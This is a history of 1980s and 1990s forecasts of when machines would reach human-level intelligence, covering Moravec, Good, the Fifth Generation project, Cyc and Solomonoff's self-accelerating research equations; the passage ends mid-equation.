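# Forecasts of when machines will reach human-level general intelligence, 1980s to 1990s

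## Machine intelligence around 1980 and the terms of the forecasts

In the 1980s and 1990s, a handful of researchers and writers published estimates of when machines would be as intelligent as people. They included the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They argued from the falling price of computing, from evolution, from commercial competition, and from the idea that a machine good enough at designing machines could improve on itself. Their forecasts were mostly for human-level machine intelligence, meaning the ability to do about the full range of intellectual work a person can.

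No machine in 1980 came close to human-level general intelligence, though some programs did one thing well. DENDRAL worked out the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, and the Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) that it already outperformed postdoctoral chemists on certain organic compounds. MYCIN, from 1974, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood better than medical students or practising doctors, but it had no concept of patients, hospitals or death, as John McCarthy points out in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). Both were expert systems, programs that answer questions in a narrow field from rules written down with human specialists. Michie judged that the software that guided Apollo to the Moon had an easier job than a robot would have in going down to the tobacconist, where it might find the stairs blocked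 or the door locked. After thirty years of work, Moravec wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), human performance in most areas seemed "as elusive as ever".

### Four events that forecasters dated

A prediction that machines will equal the brain by some year may concern any of four events.

Hardware parity is the point at which a computer can do as much processing per second as the forecaster estimates a human brain does. It depends on chips, money and a guess about how much processing neurons do, and a computer could reach it without having any useful software.

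In the Turing test, judges exchange text with a machine and with a person, and the machine passes if they cannot tell which is which. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts that Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed the test in 1950, made a forecast for the year 2000. McCarthy calls the test one-sided. He holds that a machine that passes is certainly intelligent, but that an intelligent machine might fail because it doesn't know enough about people to imitate one. He adds that some judges in restricted versions of the test have mistaken rather dumb programs for intelligent ones. A machine could therefore pass well before or well after machines reach human-level intelligence, depending on the judges and the rules.

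Human-level machine intelligence includes the ability to do the work of a chemist and a manager as well as hold a conversation. Some forecasters expected machines to surpass people at all of this soon after reaching human level. Turing wrote in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", a passage that Luke Muehlhauser reprints in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012).

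People most often confuse human-level machine intelligence with hardware parity. The title of Moravec's paper *When will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998) refers only to hardware, but the summary above the copy on the website organism.earth opens with the statement that by the 2020s affordable machines "will match the intellectual capabilities of the human brain". This treats a forecast of when the hardware will be affordable as a forecast of when machines will be intelligent. The summary has some basis in Moravec's views, because he did think that growth in computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines. He opens a chapter of his book of the same year, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, with that claim. But the claim needs its own evidence. A reader can accept every number in Moravec's extrapolation of prices, reject this claim, and expect no intelligent machine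 in the 2020s.

Muehlhauser, by then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, went back to the original texts for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level machine intelligence from between 1971 and 1992. Two are by Moravec and one is by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three are based on extending trends in computer power to the estimated computing power of the brain.

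### MIPS, price-performance and Moore's law

MIPS stands for million instructions per second. An instruction is one basic step, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. The measure is rough because an instruction on one design of computer can do more than an instruction on another, but it lets forecasters compare machines built decades apart. For brains, forecasters often needed a bigger unit, the teraops, which is a trillion operations per second, or a million MIPS.

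Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that the computers in AI laboratories stayed at about 1 MIPS for some 35 years, until around 1990. Such a machine cost a million dollars in the 1970s, but by the mid-1980s a workstation of equal power cost tens of thousands. Price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, had therefore risen somewhere between tenfold and a hundredfold. A forecaster who tracked only the speed of research machines would have seen no trend to extrapolate.

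Moore's law was behind the falling prices. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. The law strictly concerns the number of components, not speed or price, but forecasters used the term more loosely for the expectation that a dollar will buy exponentially more computing. In a 1974 chart by Moravec, the price of a transistor fell from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970, which is a halving about every 18 months.

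Given such a trend, dating hardware parity is simple arithmetic:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(speed wanted ÷ speed affordable now)

Suppose the brain does a million times as much processing as today's affordable machine. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, so the wait is 30 years if price-performance doubles every 18 months and 40 years if it doubles every two years. An error of a factor of ten in the estimate for the brain moves the date by only five years at the faster rate, which explains how people whose estimates of the brain's processing differed widely could publish fairly similar dates. The calculation does not predict what the machine will be able to do when it arrives.

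### Forecasts before 1980

The 1980s forecasts of when machines would become intelligent followed earlier predictions, the most notorious of which came from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, in a 1957 lecture. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the lecture at length. Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them. They set no year for human-level machine intelligence, saying only that "in a visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has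 been applied".

Simon and Newell's evidence was a few working programs. One found proofs in mathematics, one told the letter O from the letter A, one designed small electric motors, and one composed counterpoint on a computer at the University of Illinois. Simon warned the audience that such examples were "still very few", but he and Newell took them to show that human problem-solving was becoming less mysterious and that the remaining task was to extend this work. Extending it proved hard. The chess prediction was due by 1967, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov in a match until 1997. Simon defended the predictions in emails to a computer scientist who was writing about the Turing test, headed *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He said that they had nothing to do with that test, called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology",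 and said that he would make them again in the same position.

Simon's other famous forecast is that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually quote it from a 1965 book, but he first published it in 1960, so it fell due in 1980 or 1985 depending on the edition. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level machine intelligence, because the same passage leaves people with a comparative advantage in rough physical work, some problem-solving and face-to-face services. This objection seems weaker than Muehlhauser suggests, because people can have a comparative advantage in a task even if machines are technically capable of doing it too.

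A forecast attributed to Marvin Minsky of MIT is disputed. In November 1970 Life magazine ran Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", which would educate itself to genius level within months. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this wishful and said they would need 15 years. Minsky denied the quotation, wrote a long rebuttal, and later said that Darrach had made it up. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. The article describes the robot rolling from office to office, but Bert Raphael, who worked on it, said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach. The article also misspells the robot's name, Shakey, and calls Turing "Ronald". The quotation is poor evidence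 of what Minsky thought, though his signed statements were also optimistic. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

I. J. Good, a British statistician, forecast when an ultraintelligent machine would be built. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Because designing machines is one of those intellectual activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Vinge quotes this argument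 in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, along with Good's claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument is conditional and leaves open when the first ultraintelligent machine will arrive and how much each redesign will gain. Muehlhauser documents how Good's dates for the arrival changed. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, if anyone managed it within a century. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978 and the cost as roughly half a billion dollars, give or take a factor of ten. He reasoned that the main problem was to build the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce the whole design and only a million to produce its human form, so a machine with a baby's intelligence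 would cost many times more than one with a lizard's, and one with Newton's only slightly more than the baby. In 1965 he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. In 1970 he put it at about 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given eight years earlier.

These forecasts came from individual enthusiasts. The one poll from the period was less optimistic. Michie published it in 1973, warning that such predictions had no objective basis and that he could record only samples of opinion. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence were asked how long it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence. Of these, 27 per cent said 20 years or less, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. The median answer therefore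 fell between 1992 and 2022. Katja Grace remarks in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that this is not the absurd optimism for which the early field is famous. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Michie even ran the poll. But Muehlhauser knows of no other survey of experts on the question until 2005, so no later poll can show what specialists as a group believed in the 1980s and 1990s.

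### Why specialists stopped giving dates

In 1966 an advisory committee in the United States found no prospect of useful machine translation of general scientific text, and the government stopped funding such projects. Around 1973 DARPA, the American military research agency, cut its support for AI. In Britain a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the government to end support for AI research in all but two universities. Congress had also required DARPA to fund work tied to military missions, which gave researchers much more reason to talk about applications than about minds.

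Lack of funding cannot fully explain the scarcity of forecasts. The AI researcher and historian Nils Nilsson calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", yet forecasts did not return when funding did. Muehlhauser puts more weight on embarrassment and a change in research focus. Older researchers had seen their own forecasts fail, and the field had moved from general problem-solvers to expert systems, for which the date of human-level machine intelligence was irrelevant. Patrick Winston of MIT told Fortune magazine in 1982 that researchers were being "whipsawed by our history". In 1983 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books quoted Simon and Newell's sentence about the visible future against the field.

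Some of the reticence may have been tactical. In June 1972 ten men from machine intelligence research and related industries met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss threats that intelligent machines might pose. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting, disputes the participants' plea that it was "too early" to speculate about the effects of their work, and attributes the plea partly to threats to their funding. Those who did make forecasts kept them vague. In 1982 Minsky wrote in *Why People Think Computers Can't* that researchers were only beginning to make programs that learn and reason by analogy, and that "a generation later" people should be experimenting with programs able to write better replacements for themselves.

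There was also a principled reason for silence. McCarthy, who founded the Stanford AI project in 1963, maintained for decades that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. Moravec, his doctoral student, calls this the orthodoxy of the time. McCarthy reasoned that programs have plenty of speed and memory but can do only what their designers understand well enough to write down. In his view, if a computer needs enormous amounts of calculation to equal a person, as in chess, its designers have not understood how to do the task efficiently, and a faster machine mostly hides that lack of understanding. On this view, human-level machine intelligence could also arrive before hardware parity, on a computer far slower than the brain, if somebody had the right ideas.

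In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that reaching human-level intelligence would take five to 500 years. Thirty years later McCarthy still held that no one could predict the date, because most researchers believed fundamental new ideas were necessary.

Moravec disagreed, having found that even simple computer vision overwhelmed the laboratory's machine, and in 1976 he wrote a paper on the need for raw computing power. McCarthy replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that there was no guarantee current ideas would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power then available. He thought existing computers could achieve it if programmed well enough, and "perhaps" human-level vision too. But he granted that the shortest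 path to artificial intelligence "may well include" the millionfold increase in power that Moravec wanted.

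## The Fifth Generation project and Cyc: intelligence from encoded knowledge

McCarthy thought AI lacked ideas, and Moravec thought it lacked computing power. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who helped build DENDRAL, thought it lacked knowledge. He believed DENDRAL did well because chemists had supplied so much chemistry, and that its reasoning methods were ordinary. If he was right, people could make machines more intelligent by writing down more knowledge, and managers could budget and schedule the work. Two programmes of the 1980s took this approach. The Japanese government funded a new kind of computer that would reason over stored knowledge, and a consortium of American companies paid the computer scientist Douglas Lenat to write down common sense.

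### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began planning the Fifth Generation project in 1979. The name came from a way of classifying computers by their parts: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then two generations of increasingly dense chips. The fifth generation was meant to differ in what it did as well as in its parts. After more than a hundred committee meetings, the ministry announced the plan in October 1981, and in April 1982 it opened the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo. The director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, borrowed about 40 researchers from Japanese companies and national laboratories and insisted that all be under 35.

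ICOT was to build a prototype with a thousand processors that made between 100 million and one billion logical inferences per second, according to an official account by Koichi Furukawa reproduced in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). Speed was measured in inferences because the machine was designed for logic programming. In logic programming, a programmer writes down facts (Ann is Bob's mother, Bob is Carl's father) and rules (a parent's parent is a grandparent), and the machine works out that Ann is Carl's grandmother. Each use of a rule is one inference. Many inferences don't depend on one another, so a thousand processors can in principle divide them up.

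ICOT started with Prolog, a logic programming language from Europe, but found that it could not express several processes running at once. Kazunori Ueda, a researcher at ICOT, designed a replacement that could, and it became the core of the project's own language, KL1. Furukawa considered this the project's most important achievement.

The plan allowed three years for basic technology, four for subsystems and three for the full prototype, and ICOT later added a year for evaluation. According to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993), the total came to 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. That is close to the $450 million of public money the government had announced in 1981.

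By 1992 the project had built most of what its plan specified. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* lists parallel inference machines with about 1,000 processors in total, an operating system for them, and demonstration programs for legal reasoning, theorem proving and genetic data. These programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on one processor. Furukawa's figures imply about 200,000 inferences per second for each processor, so 1,000 processors would perform about 200 million, which is within the target range. But most of the larger programs needed ICOT's own machines, which hardly anyone outside the project had, and the ministry paid for two more years of work to move the software to ordinary Unix computers.

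In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) described the Fifth Generation project's economic impact as "probably close to zero", but he thought this was the wrong test for basic research and expected large benefits in the long run. He added that the public had mistaken a vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets.

McCarthy had seen the gap between the two nine years earlier. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, published in Reason in 1983, he wrote that building the parallel machines was a straightforward engineering task that would probably succeed. He doubted that ten years would be enough to make computers process knowledge intelligently, and he complained that the project's target level of intelligence was "ill-defined". When he asked on a visit to ICOT who was working on common sense, he was told that no one was. He thought that engineers on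 three-year loans from computer companies were unlikely to make the discoveries that common sense required.

### The case for American spending

The book that McCarthy was reviewing, which Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published in 1983, did much to create the vision that Bibel describes. In a long magazine extract, *The fifth generation*, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) told American readers that Japan was going to build computers that could hold a conversation, understand speech and pictures, learn, and make decisions. They argued that knowledge was replacing land, labour and capital as the source of national wealth, so the first country to sell machines full of knowledge would gain leverage over every other industry. They thought that Japan might have an "unequivocal advantage" by the mid-1990s.

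Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted the United States to respond "at once". They wrote that the country had a lead of two or three years but was "squandering" it at "the rate of one day per day", a line quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's review, *The great race*. They considered five responses, from muddling through to a joint venture with Japan, and preferred a national laboratory for knowledge technology.

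Some passages in the book read like forecasts of machine intelligence at or above the human level. Feigenbaum and McCorduck write of machine intelligence "faster, deeper, better than human intelligence", and they call reasoning machines a "singularity", an event so unprecedented that ordinary prediction fails. But they give no year in which a machine will do the full range of intellectual work that a person can. The products they describe are aids for professionals, managers and clerks. The Monitor's reviewer compared them to a mechanic who can work out what is wrong with a car by talking to its owner. The book's dated forecast is therefore for useful expert systems, and the grander language mostly makes them sound urgent. The Japanese plan is even further from a forecast of human-level intelligence, because a machine could make a billion inferences per second without understanding ordinary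 things such as stairs or tobacconists.

Muehlhauser similarly thinks that the enthusiasm of the early 1980s in general was mainly about narrow programs with commercial uses. Most experts in the 1980s had promised something more modest than human-level AI, contrary to the common story that they promised it and failed to deliver.

### The expert-systems boom and the warnings of 1984

American firms set up the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Britain restored the AI funding it had cut after the Lighthill report, and DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose aims included self-driving vehicles.

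Expert systems were also saving money. The best known, R1, worked out which components each order for a Digital Equipment computer required, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. According to the textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and 500 in development, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Most of the systems were modest, however. DuPont put its savings at $10 million a year, or about $100,000 for each system in use. In 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank of Yale told Fortune that the techniques were largely 20 years old and that cheaper computers had merely made them practical. Solomonoff also had doubts about expert systems as a route to general intelligence.

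That summer the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel on whether the boom would end badly. Its chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale, opened with a worst case, recorded in the panel's transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Within five years DARPA's vehicles would fail to roll, the Fifth Generation and every start-up would fail, funding for anything connected with AI would disappear, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", but he didn't think it likely.

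Schank was gloomier. He said large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had read a book on the subject. He predicted that these groups would produce less than their employers expected, and that the companies' presidents would then complain, over the heads of DARPA's programme managers, to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense. He also cited his own bad forecast. When a colleague had warned him ten years before that he was promising too much, he had replied that he could do it all in ten years, but he now thought that fifty might not be enough.

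Two other panellists were calmer. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out but thought that government money would continue. A questioner reminded him that DARPA had funded speech understanding research in the early 1970s and then cut it severely, and he put the chances of that happening again at "nil". John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built R1, argued that customers whose hopes were too high would become better informed, since a program that helps somewhat is still worth having. When someone in the audience asked him for successful expert systems other than R1, he named several but admitted that he didn't know how much money they were saving. A man from one of the fifty largest American companies reported that his group of four was already trying to drop the term "AI", which was one of the symptoms on Drew McDermott's list.

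The collapse came within McDermott's five years. The encyclopedia article *AI winter* dates the end of the market for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run the main programming language of AI, to 1987, and DARPA's cancellation of new AI spending under Strategic Computing to 1988, four years after Ohlander's assurance. Expert systems declined more slowly and reached their low point around 1993. The worst case only partly came true, because Japan funded the Fifth Generation to the end and companies kept using programs that worked. But Schank had been right that disappointed customers could lead to researchers losing their funding.

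### Cyc and the argument from common sense

Lenat based his explanation for why expert systems disappointed on two of his own programs. The first, AM, started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours in half a dozen fields. Both made discoveries that surprised him, then stopped producing them. He had expected computing time to be the limit, but decided that the programs had stopped because they knew too little to keep learning.

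In 1984 Lenat moved to MCC to build Cyc, a single store of the knowledge that everyone shares. He set out his reasoning most fully in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987), which begins from the claim that knowledge matters more than search. Its best evidence is DENDRAL. For one compound, the rules of geometry alone allow 42,867,912 possible structures. The rules of chemical bonding reduce these to about 14.7 million, and further knowledge of mass spectra and general chemistry to about 1.07 million. Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data then leave exactly one. An engineer could try to get the same result with a blind search on 43 million processors, perhaps by 1995, but in 1965 asking chemists for the rules had been enough. The example slightly overstates the value of knowledge, because a resonance spectrum is also a new measurement of the sample. Still,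 it was a serious argument against expecting faster hardware to be enough, and the economist Robin Hanson later used the knowledge argument against Moravec.

Programs that have only expert knowledge, however, fail suddenly at the edge of their field. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine a skin disease program that examines a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. Similarly, if someone drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, a person sees at once that the machine can still handle large parts but that small ones may fall through, while a scheduling program can't work this out. People cope by using general knowledge, such as that water flows downhill, and analogies with distant subjects. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) gives the example of a stuck doctor who thinks of an infection as an invading army and asks what a general would do. Understanding language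 takes the same sort of knowledge. Anyone who reads that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened can infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news, though neither fact is stated.

All this would be no use to an engineer if common sense were endless. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that it was not, and put the total at about a million "frames", a frame being a record of one concept with slots for its properties. They had three estimates:

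- An encyclopedia of 30,000 articles, at 30 frames per article, gives 900,000.
- A Japanese project to build an electronic dictionary planned on 200,000 words in each of a few languages, with one frame per word.
- Minsky supposed that people store four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood. Over the 200,000 hours that Lenat and Feigenbaum allow, this makes 800,000.

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a machine could get by with 20 to 50 per cent of the total. The agreement between the three figures is less impressive than it looks, because they all assume that knowledge comes in units about the size of a dictionary entry. They knew that counting the brain's connections gave far larger numbers, but set these aside, arguing that nobody knew how the connections stored memories.

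MCC committed itself to years of entering knowledge by hand, on the reasoning that a program that knows little learns too slowly to acquire common sense by itself, so people must supply the first large stock. Lenat's team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, looking less for the facts on the page than for what the writer had assumed the reader knew. If a factory burns coke to turn ore into metal, for example, the coke and the ore must each be worth less than the metal. More generally, a commercial process produces things worth more than those it uses up. The team expected that once Cyc knew enough of this, it would learn faster by reading, and that after reading everything people knew, it would have to make discoveries of its own to learn more.

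### Cyc's dates and what happened

Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that the hand-entry stage would take about ten years, $50 million and 200 person-years of work, and the reading stage about another ten years. The result would be a system with "human-level breadth and depth of knowledge". They also assumed that intelligent behaviour requires no undiscovered reasoning methods, which would put such a system close to human-level machine intelligence. The paper is therefore a forecast of the kind that specialists had stopped publishing, although it is missing from the collection that Muehlhauser examined. Counting from Cyc's start in 1984, the two stages would end around 2004. They wrote that there was "suggestive evidence" that the programme could be complete before 2000, which would have been ahead of their own schedule. They listed their claims in order of how strongly they believed them, with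 the dates last.

Two years later, Lenat gave firmer dates for a larger task. *When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989) reported half a million entries and forecast ten times as many by mid-1990 and ten times as many again, about 50 million, by the end of 1994. An entry is smaller than a frame, so this is not simply a fiftyfold increase on the earlier million, but Lenat was now writing of "tens of millions" of facts and other items that everybody knows. At about that point, he expected Cyc to begin learning mostly on its own, from online texts. His "tongue-in-cheek" answer to when machines would learn was September 1, 1994, ten years to the month after the project began. His evidence was that each new fact took less work to enter than the last, because the concepts it needed were already there. In *CYC*, a midterm report, Lenat and Guha (1990) argued that the project might finish within five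 years.

At the end of 1994, Cyc moved out of MCC into a company, Cycorp, with about a million assertions. That count understates the work of Lenat's team, because they tried to keep it low by replacing many particular facts with one general rule. Learning from text did not take over, which is a more telling failure. In November 1995, fourteen months after his joking date, Lenat (1995) was still explaining why the project had avoided "free-lunch tactics" such as machine learning, and was presenting prototypes for searching and combining databases.

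Hand entry continued for decades. By 2017 Cyc held some 24 million rules and assertions and had taken about 2,000 person-years, ten times the 1987 estimate. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a Cleveland Clinic system that used Cyc to let doctors search in ordinary English for patients to enrol in clinical studies. Even this use required additions to the knowledge base. Lenat said that most of the remaining knowledge to be added was specialist, in fields such as finance and cancer medicine. He thus believed that the common sense was largely in place, and by his own argument a machine at that stage should have been reading the specialist literature itself.

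### Learning from text without a hand-built start

Large language models did what Lenat had expected of Cyc's second stage, without going through the first. Such a model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, which start out random. During training, the network predicts each next piece of a word in an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly whenever the prediction is poor. Nobody enters facts by hand, such as that water flows downhill. Yet these models can explain that Wellington outlived Napoleon, and they can resolve most of the other ambiguous sentences that Lenat and Feigenbaum used to illustrate the need for world knowledge.

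Lenat and Feigenbaum were therefore right that a machine needs broad knowledge to use language well and that most of it would come from reading, but wrong that people had to supply the first part. They made this mistake partly because they believed that common sense is missing from text, since writers leave out whatever their readers already know. The 1995 article calls this the "white space" in documents. But what writers leave out still affects what they write. Few writers state that the dead don't receive news, but across billions of sentences almost nobody writes as if the dead did, and a network trained to predict the next word can learn the pattern.

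Their warning that a program which knows little should not "expect to learn a lot quickly" has held up better. Language models learn very inefficiently, needing far more text than any person reads in a lifetime. The warning stopped mattering in practice because text became abundant and computing became cheap. *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) points out that the internet arrived about a decade into Lenat's project, bringing the huge quantities of digital data that companies such as Google used to train their systems. In a 1987 paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum had listed "If only our neural net were big enough" as a wishful thought. They also observed there that people enter knowledge by hand at a fairly constant rate. Meanwhile, the amount of computing a dollar bought was doubling every year or two.

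## Solomonoff's 1985 timetable for self-accelerating research

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out what would happen when machines joined the engineers who keep lowering the price of computing. Forecasters who extrapolate that price take the engineers' work for granted. Solomonoff had earlier been the first to think of some of the basic ideas of algorithmic information theory, which, according to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, deals with the length of an object's shortest description. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) listed seven milestones, estimated the gaps between them, and wrote two equations for the period after machines could do research. He gave a rate for the intelligence explosion, whose speed Good had left open.

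### Milestones A to G

| Milestone | What it is | Solomonoff's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer meeting on AI | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including the kinds that people call creative | 1 to 50 years from 1985, with 2 to 25 "much more likely" |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and use what it has read to solve problems | 5 to 10 years after B |
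| E | A machine that solves problems about as well as a person in its own fields, presumably mathematics, science and industry | "only a few years more" |
| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G | A machine with many times the capacity of that community | About 11 years, from the equations below |

Milestone E is narrower than human-level machine intelligence. It requires a machine good enough at computer science to start the process that leads to F and G, but not one that can manage an office or sell a house.

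Solomonoff gave no calendar dates for the milestones. The transcriber of an online copy of the paper calculated the dates at the top of it, using the full 50-year range for Milestone B and counting "a few years" as ten. If "a few years" means three and Milestone B takes the more likely 2 to 25 years, Milestone E falls between 1995 and 2023.

He thought B was the main bottleneck, since few people were working on general theory and the commercial success of expert systems was drawing good graduate students away. He also doubted that a large collection of expert systems, which is how he understood Japan's Fifth Generation project, could replace a theory. Expert systems imitate conscious reasoning, and he suspected that people do much of their more interesting thinking unconsciously and in a different way. Progress on C was also poor. Newell and Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver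 to improve its own methods, and Lenat's Eurisko had not found good rules of thumb for itself.

### The growth equations

The model has four quantities and a constant:

- t is the time in years from a starting point.
- c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together. It equals 1 at the start, and the number of people stays fixed.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start.
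- R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. If R = 1, a year's budget at starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community.
- A sets how fast a community of a given size makes computing cheaper.

The first equation is

dc/dt = Rx

In words, the community grows by as many artificial researchers as the budget buys. The second is

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

which makes the percentage rate of improvement in computing per dollar proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone doubles x every four years, so A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733. This was cautious, since forecasters who relied on Moore's law usually assumed 18 months to two years. When there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, c is 2 and the doubling time falls to two years.

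To combine the equations, write the second as dx/dt = Acx and divide it by the first, which gives dx/dc = Ac/R. Integrating from c = 1 and x = 1 gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Putting this value of x into the first equation leaves

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The square makes c infinite in a finite time. In ordinary exponential growth, the rate is proportional to c, every doubling takes equally long, and c always stays finite. Here, once c is large, doubling it makes it grow four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months, so infinitely many doublings take two years in total. Solomonoff called the end of this series the "infinity point".

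For R = 0.1 he put this point at 11.11 years. Exact integration gives 11.00, and the path there looks like this:

| Years from start | Size of community (c) | Computing per dollar (x) | Time for x to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 9.8 | 10 | 87 | 5 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | 8,700 | 2 weeks |
| 11.0 | infinite | infinite | 0 |

His other printed figures are also slightly too high, at 4.62 years for R = 1 and 21.51 for R = 0.01 instead of 4.52 and 21.38, but the errors make no practical difference. Cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred delays the infinity point by only 17 years, because most of the growth comes from cheaper computing.

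### From equations to a date

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. If the price halves every four years, it falls about a thousandfold in 40 years, so ten thousand machines would cost $100 million in 2025. He took 2025 as the starting point of the equations. Each year, spending $10 million would buy the equivalent of a tenth of the community, which is the R = 0.1 case, and the infinity point would come in about 2036.

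In this example the artificial researchers match the human ones after 5.3 years, so the 11 years to Milestone G already include the time to reach Milestone F. The transcriber starts the 11 years at Milestone F, which seems to count some of the growth twice.

Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations have stopped being valid, and he claimed only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Even that growth would require computing per dollar to rise 8,700-fold on top of the thousandfold gain by 2025, to almost nine million times the 1985 level. He thought that technologies then in sight would provide "several more orders of magnitude", and admitted that beyond them he had only a faith based on past performance.

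Solomonoff compared the effect of a hundredfold increase in the research community to having relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arrive in a single year. He hoped the machines would explain each new technology to people and predict its social effects, but warned that publishing a prediction can make it false by changing people's behaviour.

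In two afterthoughts published with the paper, Solomonoff said he might have underestimated the price of brain-equivalent hardware by a factor of 3 to 10, which would delay the whole timetable by 6 to 13 years at his assumed rate of progress. But he added that he might have overestimated the size of the machine needed to match the community by at least as large a factor, because human scientists share ideas through speech, a very narrow channel, while the parts of one large machine could have full access to each other's work.

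### Diminishing returns

The second equation implies that twice as many researchers always make progress twice as fast, and that a community of constant size can keep up exponential progress for ever. Economists have found problems with both. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, which economists call "stepping on toes". And the easy discoveries come first, so later ones take more work, which they call "fishing out". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the standard equation for the two effects, from the economist Charles Jones. Applied to Solomonoff's model, it changes the second equation to

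d(ln x)/dt = A c^λ x^(−β)

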